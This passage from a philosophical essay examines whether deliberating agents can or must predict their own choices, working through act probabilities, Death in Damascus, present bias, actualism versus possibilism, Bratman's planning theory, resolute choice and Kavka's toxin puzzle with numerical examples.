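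Liu and Price attribute the disagreement between Joyce and Levi to different uses of the word "prediction" as well as "deliberation". Joyce treats intentions as beliefs, so he counts forming an intention as making a prediction, while Levi reserves the word for beliefs that rest on ordinary evidence. Both deny that deliberating agents must infer their intentions from their track records.

Joyce holds that an agent may set its record aside, while Liu and Price hold that a deliberating agent must, because it has stopped treating what it will do as a question of evidence. An agent that would choose better by consulting its record has reason to prefer Joyce's view. A further question, which is not merely verbal, is whether a credence about an act, whatever its source, should ever affect what the agent chooses.

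### Attention and games

Such credences have a modest use in saving effort. Levi held that nobody deliberates about an option they are certain not to take. Rabinowicz extends this to improbable options. If an option looks unattractive at first and the agent will probably not choose it, the agent can reasonably spend less time on it. For example, a diner who has never ordered liver need not read its description before choosing something else.

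Skipping the options it rarely takes is a sensible rule of thumb for an agent, but it can preserve bad habits, because the agent may never notice that one of those options has improved. A defender of the strong thesis could also say that the agent uses its credences about its options only to draw up a shortlist, and sets them aside when it weighs the options on it.

Game theorists assign probabilities to players' own acts more openly. Imagine two drivers approaching a crossing where a signal shows green to one and red to the other, each way round with probability 1/2. If each driver expects the other to obey the signal, each does best by obeying it too. This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, a concept due to Robert Aumann. In his 1987 argument for it, the players share a single set of probabilities for every combination of their actions. The probability that the first driver goes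 is the sum over the combinations in which she goes:

P(she goes and he waits) + P(both go) = 1/2 + 0 = 1/2.

She therefore has a probability for her own act, contrary to the strong thesis. Hájek counts this in favour of act probabilities. Rabinowicz says he does not know whether the results would hold without the shared probabilities, but he thinks game theory does not need some other kinds of self-prediction. For most purposes, for instance, players need only believe that everyone else is rational, without any belief about their own rationality.

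The crossing example is weaker evidence than it seems, because when the first driver sees a green light, she needs only the probability that the other driver will wait, given that her own light is green. Her earlier probability of 1/2 for going is part of the description of the game, and she does not use it to choose. Hájek's other example from game theory is trembling-hand equilibrium, in which players allow for a tiny probability that they will slip and do something they did not intend. But an agent that expects to slip occasionally is predicting an accident, which is not obviously the same as predicting its choice.

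### Death in Damascus

The case for act probabilities is stronger when an agent's expectations about what it will do are evidence about its situation. The standard example comes from a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. An agent in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with it, either there or in Aleppo. Death predicted weeks ago where the agent would be and wrote that city in his appointment book, and nothing the agent does can change the entry. Suppose the prediction is right 90% of the time, whichever city the agent chooses, and that surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0.

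In causal decision theory, an agent values an act by what the act would bring about, given the agent's present credences about things the act cannot affect. Here the thing it cannot affect is where Death is waiting. If p is the agent's credence that it will go to Aleppo, its credence that Death is in Aleppo is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

Staying in Damascus saves the agent if Death is in Aleppo, so staying is worth 10(0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p. Going to Aleppo saves it if Death is in Damascus, so going is worth 10(0.9 − 0.8p) = 9 − 8p.

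An agent that leans toward Aleppo, with p = 0.7, values going at 3.4 and staying at 6.6. Staying looks better, so the agent begins to lean that way. But as p falls, Death becomes more likely to be in Damascus, and staying looks worse. If p falls to 0.2, going is worth 7.4 and staying only 2.6.

Skyrms models deliberation as a series of small adjustments of this kind. At each step, the agent raises its probability for acts that are better than its current average prospect and lowers it for acts that are worse. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives one exact rule, in which the agent multiplies each act's probability by the act's value and divides by the average. At p = 0.7 the average is 0.7 × 3.4 + 0.3 × 6.6 = 4.36, so the new p is 0.7 × 3.4/4.36, or about 0.55. Repeating the calculation gives:

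| Step | p | Value of going to Aleppo | Value of staying in Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 3.40 | 6.60 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 4.63 | 5.37 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 4.93 | 5.07 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 4.99 | 5.01 |

The process settles at p = 0.5, where both acts are worth 5, from any starting point except 0 and 1. An agent that begins with p = 1 never moves, because the other act has probability zero and multiplying zero by anything leaves it at zero. So although Skyrms's model contradicts the strong thesis, it works only for agents that respect Rabinowicz's version of the weak one.

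Spohn claimed that an act's probability is irrelevant to calculating its value. This holds in the commission example but fails in Death in Damascus if the agent follows causal decision theory, because its credence about where it will go affects its credence about where Death is. Joyce therefore treats information about one's likely acts as relevant when it bears on what those acts would cause. The agent's leaning matters only as evidence about where Death is, so this does not bring back the fallacy "I am likely to do this, so I should".

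Even when an agent has probabilities for its own options, they often make no difference to its choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take one closed box or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the open one. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, explains that as an agent becomes more confident that it will take both boxes, it should become less confident that the million is there. But this lowers the value of both options equally, so taking both is still worth $1,000 more, however likely the agent thinks it is to do so.

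Levi would deny that a deliberating agent has any value of p to put into these formulas. Without one, the agent cannot evaluate 0.1 + 0.8p, so it has no credence about where Death is and cannot calculate the causal value of either act. Hájek takes this as a reason to allow act probabilities. Joyce reports that Levi instead called a causal theory incoherent if it needs them.

An agent of Levi's kind could still reason conditionally. If it goes to Aleppo, Death is there with probability 0.9, so going is worth 1 if it goes, and staying is worth 1 if it stays. Agents reason this way in evidential decision theory, where an act is as good as the news that one has done it. In the original version of that theory, these conditional probabilities were calculated from the probabilities of acts, but Rabinowicz argues that an agent could have the conditional ones alone. Death in Damascus therefore supports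 act probabilities only for people who already prefer causal decision theory. At p = 0.5, the causal value of each act is 5, compared with an evidential value of 1, although the agent knows that it will probably die whether it goes or stays.

Joyce holds that causal decision theory tells an agent how to evaluate acts at each moment, but that the agent should act on an evaluation only after taking account of all the relevant evidence it has. He therefore rejects the common picture of the theory, in which an agent should do whatever looks best when it starts to deliberate. In Death in Damascus, the relevant evidence includes the evaluation itself, since finding that staying looks better is a sign that the agent will stay. At p = 0.5 the agent has no more evidence of this kind to take into account, and it may choose either city. Frank Arntzenius has a related theory in which the outcome of rational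 deliberation is the set of credences itself. As Fusco notes, an agent can follow his theory even if it has no way to choose at random. Neither Joyce nor Arntzenius gives the agent a reason to choose one city over the other.

It is also unsettled how a change in an act's probability should affect the agent's other beliefs. In Joyce's main example, taken from the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can shoot a bad king. Shooting is worth 10 if the agent has a steady hand and −10 if the agent has a brain lesion that would make it miss. Refraining is worth 0. Of the people in the agent's position, 30% have the lesion. Those with the lesion shoot 70% of the time, and those without it shoot 10% of the time. At first the agent's credence that it will shoot is 0.28, and shooting has an expected value of 4. But leaning toward shooting is evidence of the lesion, and the two acts have equal expected value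 once the probability of the lesion reaches 0.5.

If the agent keeps fixed how strongly shooting indicates the lesion, its deliberation ends with a 0.6 probability of shooting. If it instead keeps fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot, the probability is 0.4. Joyce connects the first method with the idea that the lesion doesn't influence the agent's choice, and the second with the idea that the lesion partly causes that choice. He leans toward the second method but says he has no principled argument against the first.

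### Forecasts that favour themselves

In Death in Damascus, expecting to do something makes it look worse. Fusco examines a case where expecting to do something makes it look better. An agent in Hoboken can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor that is practically never wrong has left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted that the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted that the agent would go. If q is the agent's credence that it will go, going is worth $15q and staying is worth $10(1 − q).

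Suppose that the agent has stayed in Hoboken for years and starts with q = 0.25. Going is then worth $3.75 and staying $7.50. Following Skyrms's method, the agent grows more confident that it will stay, and it ends up with $10. If it had started with q above 0.4, it would have ended up with $15. Which act is rational therefore depends on a forecast based on habit, and in this case the rational act is the less profitable one.

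Fusco proposes a more permissive rule. An agent may choose any act that would still look at least as good as the alternatives once the agent was nearly certain of doing it. Both staying and going pass this test, so the agent may take the bus. As q increases, the agent's overall prospects fall from about 6.56 at q = 0.25 to 6 at q = 0.4, then rise to 15 at q = 1. Under Fusco's rule, the agent still needs credences about its acts, but its initial credence no longer commits it to staying in Hoboken.

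Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, considers any such dependence on predictions of one's own choice a defect in causal decision theory. On this view, choosing an act should not change whether it is permitted. Gallow still defends the comparisons behind the theory's advice. For example, an agent on the road to Aleppo is right to think that staying in Damascus would have saved their life.

The same dependence appears when an agent has reliable news from the future. In one of Gallow's cases, a pauper about to go into battle can spend his life savings on armour. He has a 90% chance of surviving with it and a 10% chance without it. An oracle tells him that he will survive. He values his life at 10 and his savings at 1. If c is his credence that he will buy the armour, buying is worth 9 + c and not buying is worth 11 − 9c, so buying is better only when c is above 0.2. If he is going to buy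 the armour, the prophecy is that he will survive wearing it, which is no evidence about whether he would have survived without it. So he can't conclude from the prophecy alone that he would survive anyway and should save his money.

Gallow imagines an agent that can have either $1 or $100 and learns from an oracle that it will take the $1. It should still take the $100, because the prophecy changes neither the amounts nor what the agent wants. As it reaches for the $100, it should become less and less sure that the prophecy was true. Gallow compares taking the $1 because of the prophecy to staying in bed before an important meeting because one is going to miss it anyway. The person in bed may well know that he will miss the meeting, but only because he is going to stay in bed, and he would not know it if he got up. An agent can therefore have excellent grounds for predicting that it will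 choose badly and still have every reason to choose differently, as long as it does not take the prediction for granted while it decides.

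## The view that later choices must be predicted

An agent told that it will take $1 can falsify the prediction by taking the $100 instead, but it has no such control today over a choice it will face next month. Levi limited the crowding-out thesis to the present choice for a similar reason. Finishing the commission is not yet an option at stage 1, so Levi holds, according to Rabinowicz, that the agent may predict that choice just as it predicts other people's choices.

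Liu and Price's breakfast example shows how a later choice could become a present one. The owner could bill her guest for tomorrow's toast if she required guests to order a day ahead. Ordering the toast would then be one of the guest's options today, because he could settle the question now even though he would eat the toast tomorrow. By the crowding-out thesis, he could no longer forecast whether he would order it.

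Howard Sobel remarked to Rabinowicz that people mostly deliberate about what to do later, so they need to know how likely they are to carry out what they decide. Rabinowicz thinks defenders of the thesis can agree, since they object only to predicting the choice itself. But Levi counts an act as an option only if the agent is certain that it will perform the act once it chooses to. So if the agent doubts that it would finish the commission, "accept and finish" is not one of its options at stage 1.

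### What the strong thesis leaves open

The strong thesis still rules out some forecasts of later acts, because Spohn's ban also covers anything that depends on a present option. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to accept a commission, which it can finish only if it accepts. It finishes nine in ten of the commissions it accepts, and its overall credence that it will finish this one is 0.45. Its credence that it will accept must then be 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. Since the strong thesis rules out this credence about accepting, it also rules out the credence of 0.45 about finishing.

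The agent may keep 0.9 as its probability of finishing given that it accepts, and calculating 15p − 5 requires no other probability. Levi likewise allows the agent credences about what it will choose at stage 2 given each of the two options at stage 1.

Rabinowicz points out that conditional credences can determine the forbidden number if the agent has them in both directions. Suppose the agent also has a credence of 1/11 that it will have accepted the commission, given that it does not finish it. Together with p = 0.9, this fixes its credence in accepting at 0.5. An agent of Levi's kind can avoid this by reasoning only from what it might do now to what it would do later, which is all it needs for its decision.

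In 1978 Spohn seems to have considered extending the thesis to later acts. Frederic Schick also considered this in 2000. Writing about the weak thesis, he argued that people can agonise over a future act in advance, so it is already an option for them in a sense. But someone can agonise today over whether she will finish a piece of work next month without being able to settle it today.

Rabinowicz has a second way to show that the betting argument he built from Spohn's ideas proves too much. Suppose someone offers a woman a bet on whether she will go running tomorrow. She can take the bet now, so by the strong thesis she has no credence that she will take it. But if her credence that she will run is 0.9 given that she takes the bet, 0.4 given that she refuses it, and 0.5 overall, then her credence that she will take it must be

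(0.5 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.2.

To avoid this credence, she would have to give up the 0.5. Rabinowicz replies that usually nobody is offering such a bet, and that often nothing a person can do now affects whether she will perform some later act. By 1999 Spohn had changed his mind and allowed agents to have probabilities for their future acts but not for their present ones.

Rabinowicz uses a short game to show what agents would lose without such forecasts. Player X moves first, then Y, then X again:

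```
X: down -> 9 for each player
   up   -> Y: down -> 0 for each
              up   -> X: down -> 0 for each
                         up   -> 10 for each
```

Backward induction solves such a problem by starting with the last choice and working back to the first. At the last move, X does best by going up. Y has nothing to lose by going up before that, so X can be fairly sure that Y will. But X also has to be sure that he himself will go up at the last move. If his credence in this is r, starting with up is worth 10r, which beats a certain 9 only if r is above 0.9. If he may not forecast his own last move, he cannot make this comparison.

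Levi's distinction between present and later choices is hard to apply to an agent who cannot tell them apart. In a case that Rabinowicz takes from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, an absentminded driver faces the same kind of choice more than once and does not know whether he has faced it before. To predict the results of his present choice, he may need to estimate what he will do next time. But he will then have the same beliefs and preferences and decide in the same way, so the estimate applies equally to his present choice. Levi allows him to predict his later choice but not his present one, although he has the same grounds for both predictions.

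### Choosing a strategy and choosing step by step

A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice node it might reach. Decision theorists call the tree of successive choices the extensive form of a problem. In the normal form, the agent instead picks one complete strategy at the start. The normal form of the commission is a list of three strategies:

| Strategy | Value |
|---|---|
| Decline | 0 |
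| Accept, then finish | 10 |
| Accept, then abandon | −5 |

An agent choosing from this list takes "accept, then finish", whatever its record. In the extensive form, it chooses only between accepting and declining, and it declines if it estimates p at 0.2.

Many theorists treat the normal and extensive forms of a decision problem as equivalent. Levi maintains that the crowding-out thesis rules out this equivalence. In the normal form, the agent chooses a whole strategy. If a strategy includes finishing, the agent must be certain that it would finish if it chose that strategy. In the extensive form, finishing is a later choice, so the agent may predict whether it will finish and may doubt that it will.

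As part of a larger argument, Levi discusses the economist Peter Hammond in *Consequentialism and sequential choice* (Levi 2012, first published in 1991). Hammond had used the equivalence of the two forms to argue that a rational agent must be able to rank all its options. Levi thought an agent could be rational without such a ranking if its values conflicted or it had no precise probabilities. If the two forms are not equivalent, one of Hammond's premises is false.

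The two forms can still lead to the same choice. In the commission case, the agent should accept under either form whenever p is above 1/3. The results differ only for an agent with good reason to doubt itself.

Checking that a plan makes sense at every step does not replace a forecast of whether the agent will follow it. Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable if it would be rational to pick it from a list of all possible plans, and rationally implementable if the agent could rationally do what the plan says at each choice point. "Accept, then finish" passes both tests, because it is the best plan on the list and, once the agent has accepted, finishing gives it 10 instead of −5. But an agent that finishes one commission in five will still probably fail to carry it out.

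### Naive and sophisticated choosers

Economists came to the question through preferences that change in predictable ways. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who spreads the consumption of a fixed stock over time and can revise the plan later. The person gives each future date a weight that depends on how far away it is. These weights change as the dates come closer, so the plan that looks best today may not look best next month, even if everything goes as expected.

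The same thing can happen with a commission. Suppose finishing it takes a month of work that costs the agent 20, and the client pays 30 the month after, for a net gain of 10. If the agent abandons the work, it avoids the cost but owes a penalty of 5 in the month when the client would have paid. Stage 1 comes a month before the work. The agent gives full weight to the current month and half weight to every later month, an extreme form of what economists now call present bias.

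| | Value at stage 1 | Value at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing | −10 + 15 = 5 | −20 + 15 = −5 |
| Abandoning | −2.5 | −2.5 |

At stage 1 the agent would most like to accept the work and then finish it. When the work is due to begin, the agent would rather abandon it.

Strotz showed that a person who keeps reconsidering will always confirm earlier plans only if the weights shrink by the same proportion in every period. If the agent's weights were 1, 1/2 and 1/4, finishing would be worth −10 + 7.5 = −2.5 at stage 1, and abandoning would be worth −1.25. By stage 2 both figures would have doubled, to −5 and −2.5. Abandoning would look better at both stages, so the agent would decline from the start and have nothing to regret.

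A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes it will follow through. With the weights in the table, it accepts the work and then abandons it. Strotz called people spendthrifts if they fail to notice this pattern in themselves. A sophisticated chooser first works out what it will do at stage 2, then looks for what Strotz described as "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". It sees that it would abandon the work, so it compares −2.5 with 0 and declines. Strotz saw no merit in sticking to a plan just because it once looked best, which is what a resolute chooser does.

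Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers who share an estate. Each year the eldest divides the income, knowing that he will soon die and the next brother will be in charge. He can favour whom he likes this year, but he can only predict what his successor will do, unless he can tie up the estate in advance. This is close to Levi's view that an agent may forecast its own later choices as it would another person's.

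Strotz's sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices from its future preferences. Those preferences are not enough for a prediction in the original commission, where the agent prefers finishing to abandoning throughout. Working backward from them, it would conclude that it will finish, so it would set p to 1 and accept, as a naive chooser does. But if it has finished only one commission in five, it usually fails to act on its preferences. A sophisticated chooser therefore has to consult its record as well.

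With p = 0.2, the naive agent accepts and loses 2 on average, while the sophisticated agent declines. A sophisticated agent can also accept different work. Suppose there is also a smaller commission that pays 3, with the same penalty of 5, and that the agent finishes four in five of these. The smaller commission is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 on average. The sophisticated agent takes it, while the naive agent takes the larger one because 10 is more than 3.

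A poor forecast can leave a sophisticated agent worse off than a naive one. An agent that finishes 60% of its commissions but believes it finishes 30% will value accepting at −0.5 and decline, although accepting would earn it 4 on average. An agent has to predict its later choice only when the prediction could change what it should do now. If the client drops the penalty, for example, accepting is worth 10p, which is never less than the 0 from declining, so the agent can accept without a forecast.

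Even an accurate forecast cannot prevent some losses. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A Russian nobleman of 20 is a fervent leftist who will inherit $100,000 at 60, and he knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent rightist. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. Signing looks best to him now whether or not he expects the later gift, since his donation will either help the left or cancel out the help to the right. At 60 the same reasoning favours the right-wing gift. He therefore makes two donations that cancel out, although at both ages he would prefer making neither to making both.

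Hedden compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. Philosophers have often concluded that preferences leading to such losses must be irrational. Hedden disagrees because the nobleman, who cannot bind his older self, can never choose the whole sequence. At 20 he can decide only about the contract, and at 60 only about the second gift.

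### What an agent ought to do if it would fail

Possibilists and actualists disagree about Professor Procrastinate because they accept different general principles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the positions, possibilists hold that people ought to do an act if it is part of the best series of acts they can perform over their lives. On a simple version of actualism, people ought to do an act if doing it would turn out better than doing anything else.

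Both sides usually write as if there were a fact about what the agent would do. *Probabilism* offers a middle position for those who think freedom requires an open future.

Actualism seems contradictory. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who defended it in 1986, conceded that on their view Professor Procrastinate ought to say no and also ought to say yes and then write. In the commission example, if the agent would abandon the work after accepting it, declining is better than accepting. But accepting and finishing is better than anything else the agent can do, so it seems that it ought to do that too. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's explanation that the relevant options depend on which question someone is asking. Whether to accept is a different question from whether to accept and finish.

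In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter add that the professor can still do everything he ought. His reason for saying no is that he would not write after saying yes. If he said yes and then wrote, he would no longer have that reason.

Hedden thinks this reply works only for what people ought to do given all the facts. A person making a decision has to go by what she believes. If she later wrote the piece, her belief that she would fail to write it would turn out to be false, but she would still hold that belief when deciding. She would therefore still get conflicting advice, to decline and also to accept and write.

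Hedden removes the conflict by counting only the decisions an agent can make now as its options. He argues for this with the example of a hiker at a raging creek. If she can cross it but doubts that she can, it is implausible that she ought to cross. If she believes she can cross but is wrong, telling her to cross is telling her to do something she can't. But whether she can decide to cross normally depends only on her own beliefs and desires.

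Hedden considers an exception in which a demon would strike the hiker down just before she made a certain decision. He replies that the demands of rationality do not apply to her then. The answer is awkward, but it matters little for planning, because the agent in the commission cannot finish at stage 1 even without a demon.

In Hedden's version of Professor Procrastinate, someone believes that if she agreed to write an article, she would not write it. Hedden considers the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that people cannot decide to do what they believe they would fail to do. If Bratman is right, deciding to accept and write is not one of her options. Even if she could make that decision, she would expect it to end badly. Either way, she ought to decide to decline, and she has no second obligation that conflicts with this one.

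Hedden's account requires the agent to predict more than Levi's does. Hedden treats even the present act as something the agent expects to follow from its decision, while Levi treats the act itself as the option as long as the agent is sure that its choice would be effective. But Hedden's account lets an agent use a different p for different decisions. An agent might finish one commission in five when it only decides to accept, but half of them when it also decides exactly when it will do the work. The first decision is worth −2 and the second 15 × 0.5 − 5 = 2.5, so it should make the second.

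Securitism, a rival view that Timmerman and Cohen think worth taking seriously, holds that a later act is an option for an agent now if the agent's present intentions would ensure that the act happens. For example, if a firm enough intention today would lead the agent to finish a task, it can choose now to accept the task and finish it. The agent still needs some idea of how it would respond to its own intention.

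### Whether forecasting excuses weakness

An agent that turns down work because it would give up seems to be using its own fault as an excuse. Timmerman and Cohen object that actualism lets people avoid obligations in this way, and that it can even prescribe horrible acts. Suppose a man will burn down his neighbour's house tomorrow unless he vents his anger today by breaking the windows. He could leave the house alone on both days. Actualists have to say that he ought to break the windows today, since otherwise he will burn the house down. Possibilists can say that he ought to leave the house alone, but Timmerman and Cohen point out that possibilism can require acts that lead to the worst outcome, such as the professor agreeing to a review that she will never write.

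Naive choosers do not make excuses in advance, but only because they ignore their track records. They keep accepting commissions and then abandoning them, and their clients may suffer as well.

A sophisticated chooser can use a forecast that it will give up as a reason to decline work, but not as a reason to abandon work it has already accepted. Once it has accepted, finishing is one of its present options and is worth 10, compared with −5 for abandoning, whatever its past record. If it reasoned that it should give up now because it usually does, it would commit the fallacy that Joyce describes. The same is true on Hedden's account, as long as deciding to finish would still lead it to finish.

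Hedden answers the charge by arguing that a decision can be right while the person who makes it is still open to criticism. If a woman declines because she really is weak-willed, her decision is rational, but she may be at fault for lacking control over her later self. If she used to be weak-willed and her past failures have left her with a reasonable but mistaken belief that she still is, her past self is at fault. If she had no good evidence that she would fail, her mistake was forming the belief. She avoids all criticism only if she had good but misleading evidence that did not result from her own past irrationality.

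This answers the charge better in some cases than in others. In the commission, the agent's unreliability harms the agent itself, because by declining it gives up the 10 it could have earned by accepting and finishing. When Professor Procrastinate declines, she is spared the work, but the student ends up with a second-rate job offer. Criticising her character afterward does not help the student, which may be why the charge seems more serious in ethics than in decisions about one's own interests.

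## The view that a plan settles later actions

A sophisticated chooser treats its later self much like another person, predicting what that self will do and acting accordingly. People with plans seldom think of themselves this way. Someone who has decided to fly home on Sunday usually assumes she will go and starts thinking about how to get to the airport, without estimating how likely she is to go.

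### Plans as fixed points

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding at the time. He gives two reasons. Deliberation takes time and effort that people may not be able to spare when the moment comes, and people have to coordinate with one another and with their own later actions.

The decision to fly on Sunday gives the traveller a further problem, how to get to the airport, and narrows the solutions. If she also plans to see a friend that afternoon, she can't take the afternoon limousine, so she only has to compare a taxi with a bus. Unless something relevant changes, she does not reconsider whether to fly.

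An agent that has settled on accepting the commission and finishing it can reason in the same way without a value for p. It asks which mornings to work and turns down other jobs that would take up those mornings.

Plans can also settle choices that preferences leave open, and that therefore cannot be predicted from preferences alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are so different that neither is better, but they are not equally good either. Abraham could reasonably set out for the mountain, and he could reasonably turn back at its foot. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because by then he has damaged his son's trust. He can avoid this outcome by making a plan and keeping to it as long as nothing is wrong with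 it.

Bratman accepts that people may sometimes drop their plans. But reconsidering takes time and can upset other arrangements, so it can be reasonable to carry on with a plan that one would drop after thinking it over. Suppose that halfway through the commission, another client offers work that would leave the agent with 10.5, after the penalty for abandoning the first job. If the agent would lose 1 by reconsidering, switching would leave it with only 9.5, so it does better to carry on and earn 10. If the new work would leave it with 14 before that loss, reconsidering would be worthwhile.

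An agent often can't tell which case it is in without doing the thinking it hopes to avoid. Bratman therefore relies on habits about when to reconsider, which he judges by how well they serve the agent over time. Suppose a rival offer comes up during each of ten commissions, only one of these offers is better, by 6 units, and reconsidering leaves the agent 1 unit worse off each time. An agent that always reconsiders gains 6 and loses 10, so it ends up 4 units behind an agent that never reconsiders. On Bratman's theory, the second agent has the better habit, and it acts reasonably each time it carries on out of habit, even when it misses the better offer.

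Treating a plan as settling later actions removes the need for a fresh forecast at every step, but not the need for self-knowledge. Bratman remarks that someone starting a book benefits from knowing that she doesn't easily drop her plans, because this helps justify the sacrifices she makes early on. That knowledge is a prediction about how readily she will change her mind. An agent that finishes only one commission in five lacks that assurance. If it turns down other work because it assumes the commission will keep it busy, it may lose that work and then abandon the commission too.

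### Resolute choice and resolutions

Bratman's habits protect plans mainly against new information, but Strotz's spendthrift changes preferences when the time comes to act, without learning anything new. Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice as a remedy in a 1990 book. A resolute chooser adopts a plan that it does well to adopt and later follows it, even if it then prefers another act. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier hold that a rational agent follows whatever way of deliberating serves it best, and that this differs from always picking the act that serves it best.

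Neither Gauthier nor McClennen recommends sticking to just any plan. Gauthier, in a passage Mintoff quotes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, requires that the agent expect to do better by keeping the commitment than it would have done with no commitment. McClennen similarly requires, according to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, that the agent be able to defend the plan both when it makes the plan and when it has to act.

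This condition matters in the commission with delayed payment, which the present-biased agent is glad to accept at stage 1. By stage 2 it values finishing at −5, so it would rather have declined and got 0. By its stage 2 preferences, the plan has made it worse off than making no commitment would have, so resolute choice does not require it to finish.

Now suppose a client pays 10 in advance, the work costs the agent 2, and there is no penalty for abandoning it. The client can tell which agents intend to finish and pays only those. Once paid, the agent could save 2 by abandoning the work. But if it finishes, it still has 8, and without the commitment it would have had nothing. The plan therefore passes the test, and a resolute agent finishes.

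Bratman reaches the opposite verdict in both cases. He later added a condition about regret, which requires a planner to consider how it will see matters when the plan is over. In the commission with delayed payment, an agent that finishes will be glad it kept going, because on payday it will have 30 against a cost of 20 that it has already paid. An agent that gives up will owe 5 and be sorry it did not finish. With payment in advance, an agent that takes the 10 and gives up has nothing to regret, at least on its own account.

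Richard Holton's account of resolutions deals with temptation more directly. A resolution, in his sense, is an intention formed to withstand inclinations that a person expects to have later. When the temptation comes, her judgement may shift along with her desires, so that giving in seems best. It can still be rational for her not to reconsider, because she formed the resolution to guard against this change of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) credits Holton with distinguishing a failure of will from acting against one's better judgement. On his view, a person's will fails when she gives up a resolution too readily, even if she now thinks it best to give it up.

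An agent that foresees the temptation at stage 2 could therefore resolve at stage 1 to finish and then refuse to reconsider. To do so, it has to predict what will tempt it. But it predicts only its later inclinations, and its resolution settles how it acts on them.

### The toxin puzzle

The best-known objection to resolute choice comes from *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983). A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, the money will be in her account by ten the next morning. She may then change her mind and keep the money. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

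In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person is offered a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make her ill for a day. Most people would accept a day's illness for that much money. But by the afternoon she will already have been paid or not, and drinking can't change that. She knows at midnight that when the afternoon comes she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. She can't get around this by planning to change her mind after midnight, because then she doesn't intend to drink. Kavka concludes that people cannot intend whatever they like, because their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, much as their evidence limits what they can believe.

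The puzzle is a problem for anyone who hopes that planning can replace self-prediction. The woman could form the intention to drink if she could count on herself to do it, but her prediction that she won't drink prevents her from forming it.

McClennen replies that a resolute chooser would intend to drink the toxin, and would still drink it after collecting the million. He adds that Bratman ought to agree, because if the benefits of coordinating with one's later self can justify a habit of keeping to plans, they can justify a habit that includes drinking the toxin. A person with this habit gets the million.

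Bratman answers that his theory covers habits only where it isn't obvious to the agent that dropping the plan would be better. In the afternoon it is obvious, so an agent that drank anyway would be like the rule-follower whom the philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused of "superstitious rule-worship". That person accepts a rule only because following it has good results, but still follows it when breaking it would plainly have better results. In the example of the ten rival offers, Bratman would likewise want the agent to take the good offer if it could see at a glance which one it was.

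Bratman conjectures that resolute choice may suit a planning program, even though it would be irrational for a person who reflects on her reasons. The program's designer can choose the rule for reconsidering that works best overall and write it into the program. The designer does not have to follow the rule and question it at the same time, so Smart's objection does not apply. Such a program could keep to its plans without predicting that it will, because its designer has already settled how it treats them. But if the program could also examine and change its own rule, it would presumably face the same difficulty as the person.

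Many philosophers find it absurd to call drinking the toxin rational, and the case for calling it rational depends on whether we are evaluating the agent or the act. It is better to be the kind of agent that drinks, but it does not follow that drinking is a good choice for someone who already has the money. McClennen and Gauthier have to deny that it can be better to be that kind of agent if drinking is not a good choice.

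### Why a later self should comply

If adopting a plan gave the agent an extra reason to carry it out, people could make bad acts rational just by deciding on them. Suppose an agent rashly accepts a job that will leave it with −7 if it finishes and −5 if it gives up. If its decision added 3 to the value of finishing, finishing would be worth −4 and become the better option. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Bratman agrees that decisions can't make bad acts rational in this way.

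In Bratman's account, an agent with an intention is subject to demands of consistency. An agent that intends to finish, and believes that it can do so only by working mornings, is irrational if it doesn't plan to work mornings. In his later work, Bratman holds that the agent can correct this either by planning to work mornings or by giving up the intention to finish. That blocks bootstrapping, because the demand never counts in favour of the bad act itself. But it also weakens the claim that a plan settles what the agent will do, since the agent can satisfy the demand by dropping the plan.

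Bratman's critics ask why agents should meet this demand. He originally appealed to the long-run benefits of planning. If those benefits give the agent a reason for each planned act, the bootstrapping problem returns. If they don't, the agent merely has good reason to acquire an irrational habit of thought. Bratman has since argued that consistency over time is part of governing one's own life, and that governing one's own life is valuable apart from its results. Philosophers still dispute whether this answers the critics.

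In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman asks how an intention can make it rational for a person to follow through even if she would decide otherwise on thinking again. What is rational at that moment presumably depends on how things look to her then. Hinchman answers that people understand their lives partly as stories, and that a person who forms an intention expects the story she has begun to move her later self to follow through. This may well describe how some plans succeed. But that expectation is a self-prediction, so Hinchman's answer relies on the kind of belief that plans might have seemed to make unnecessary.

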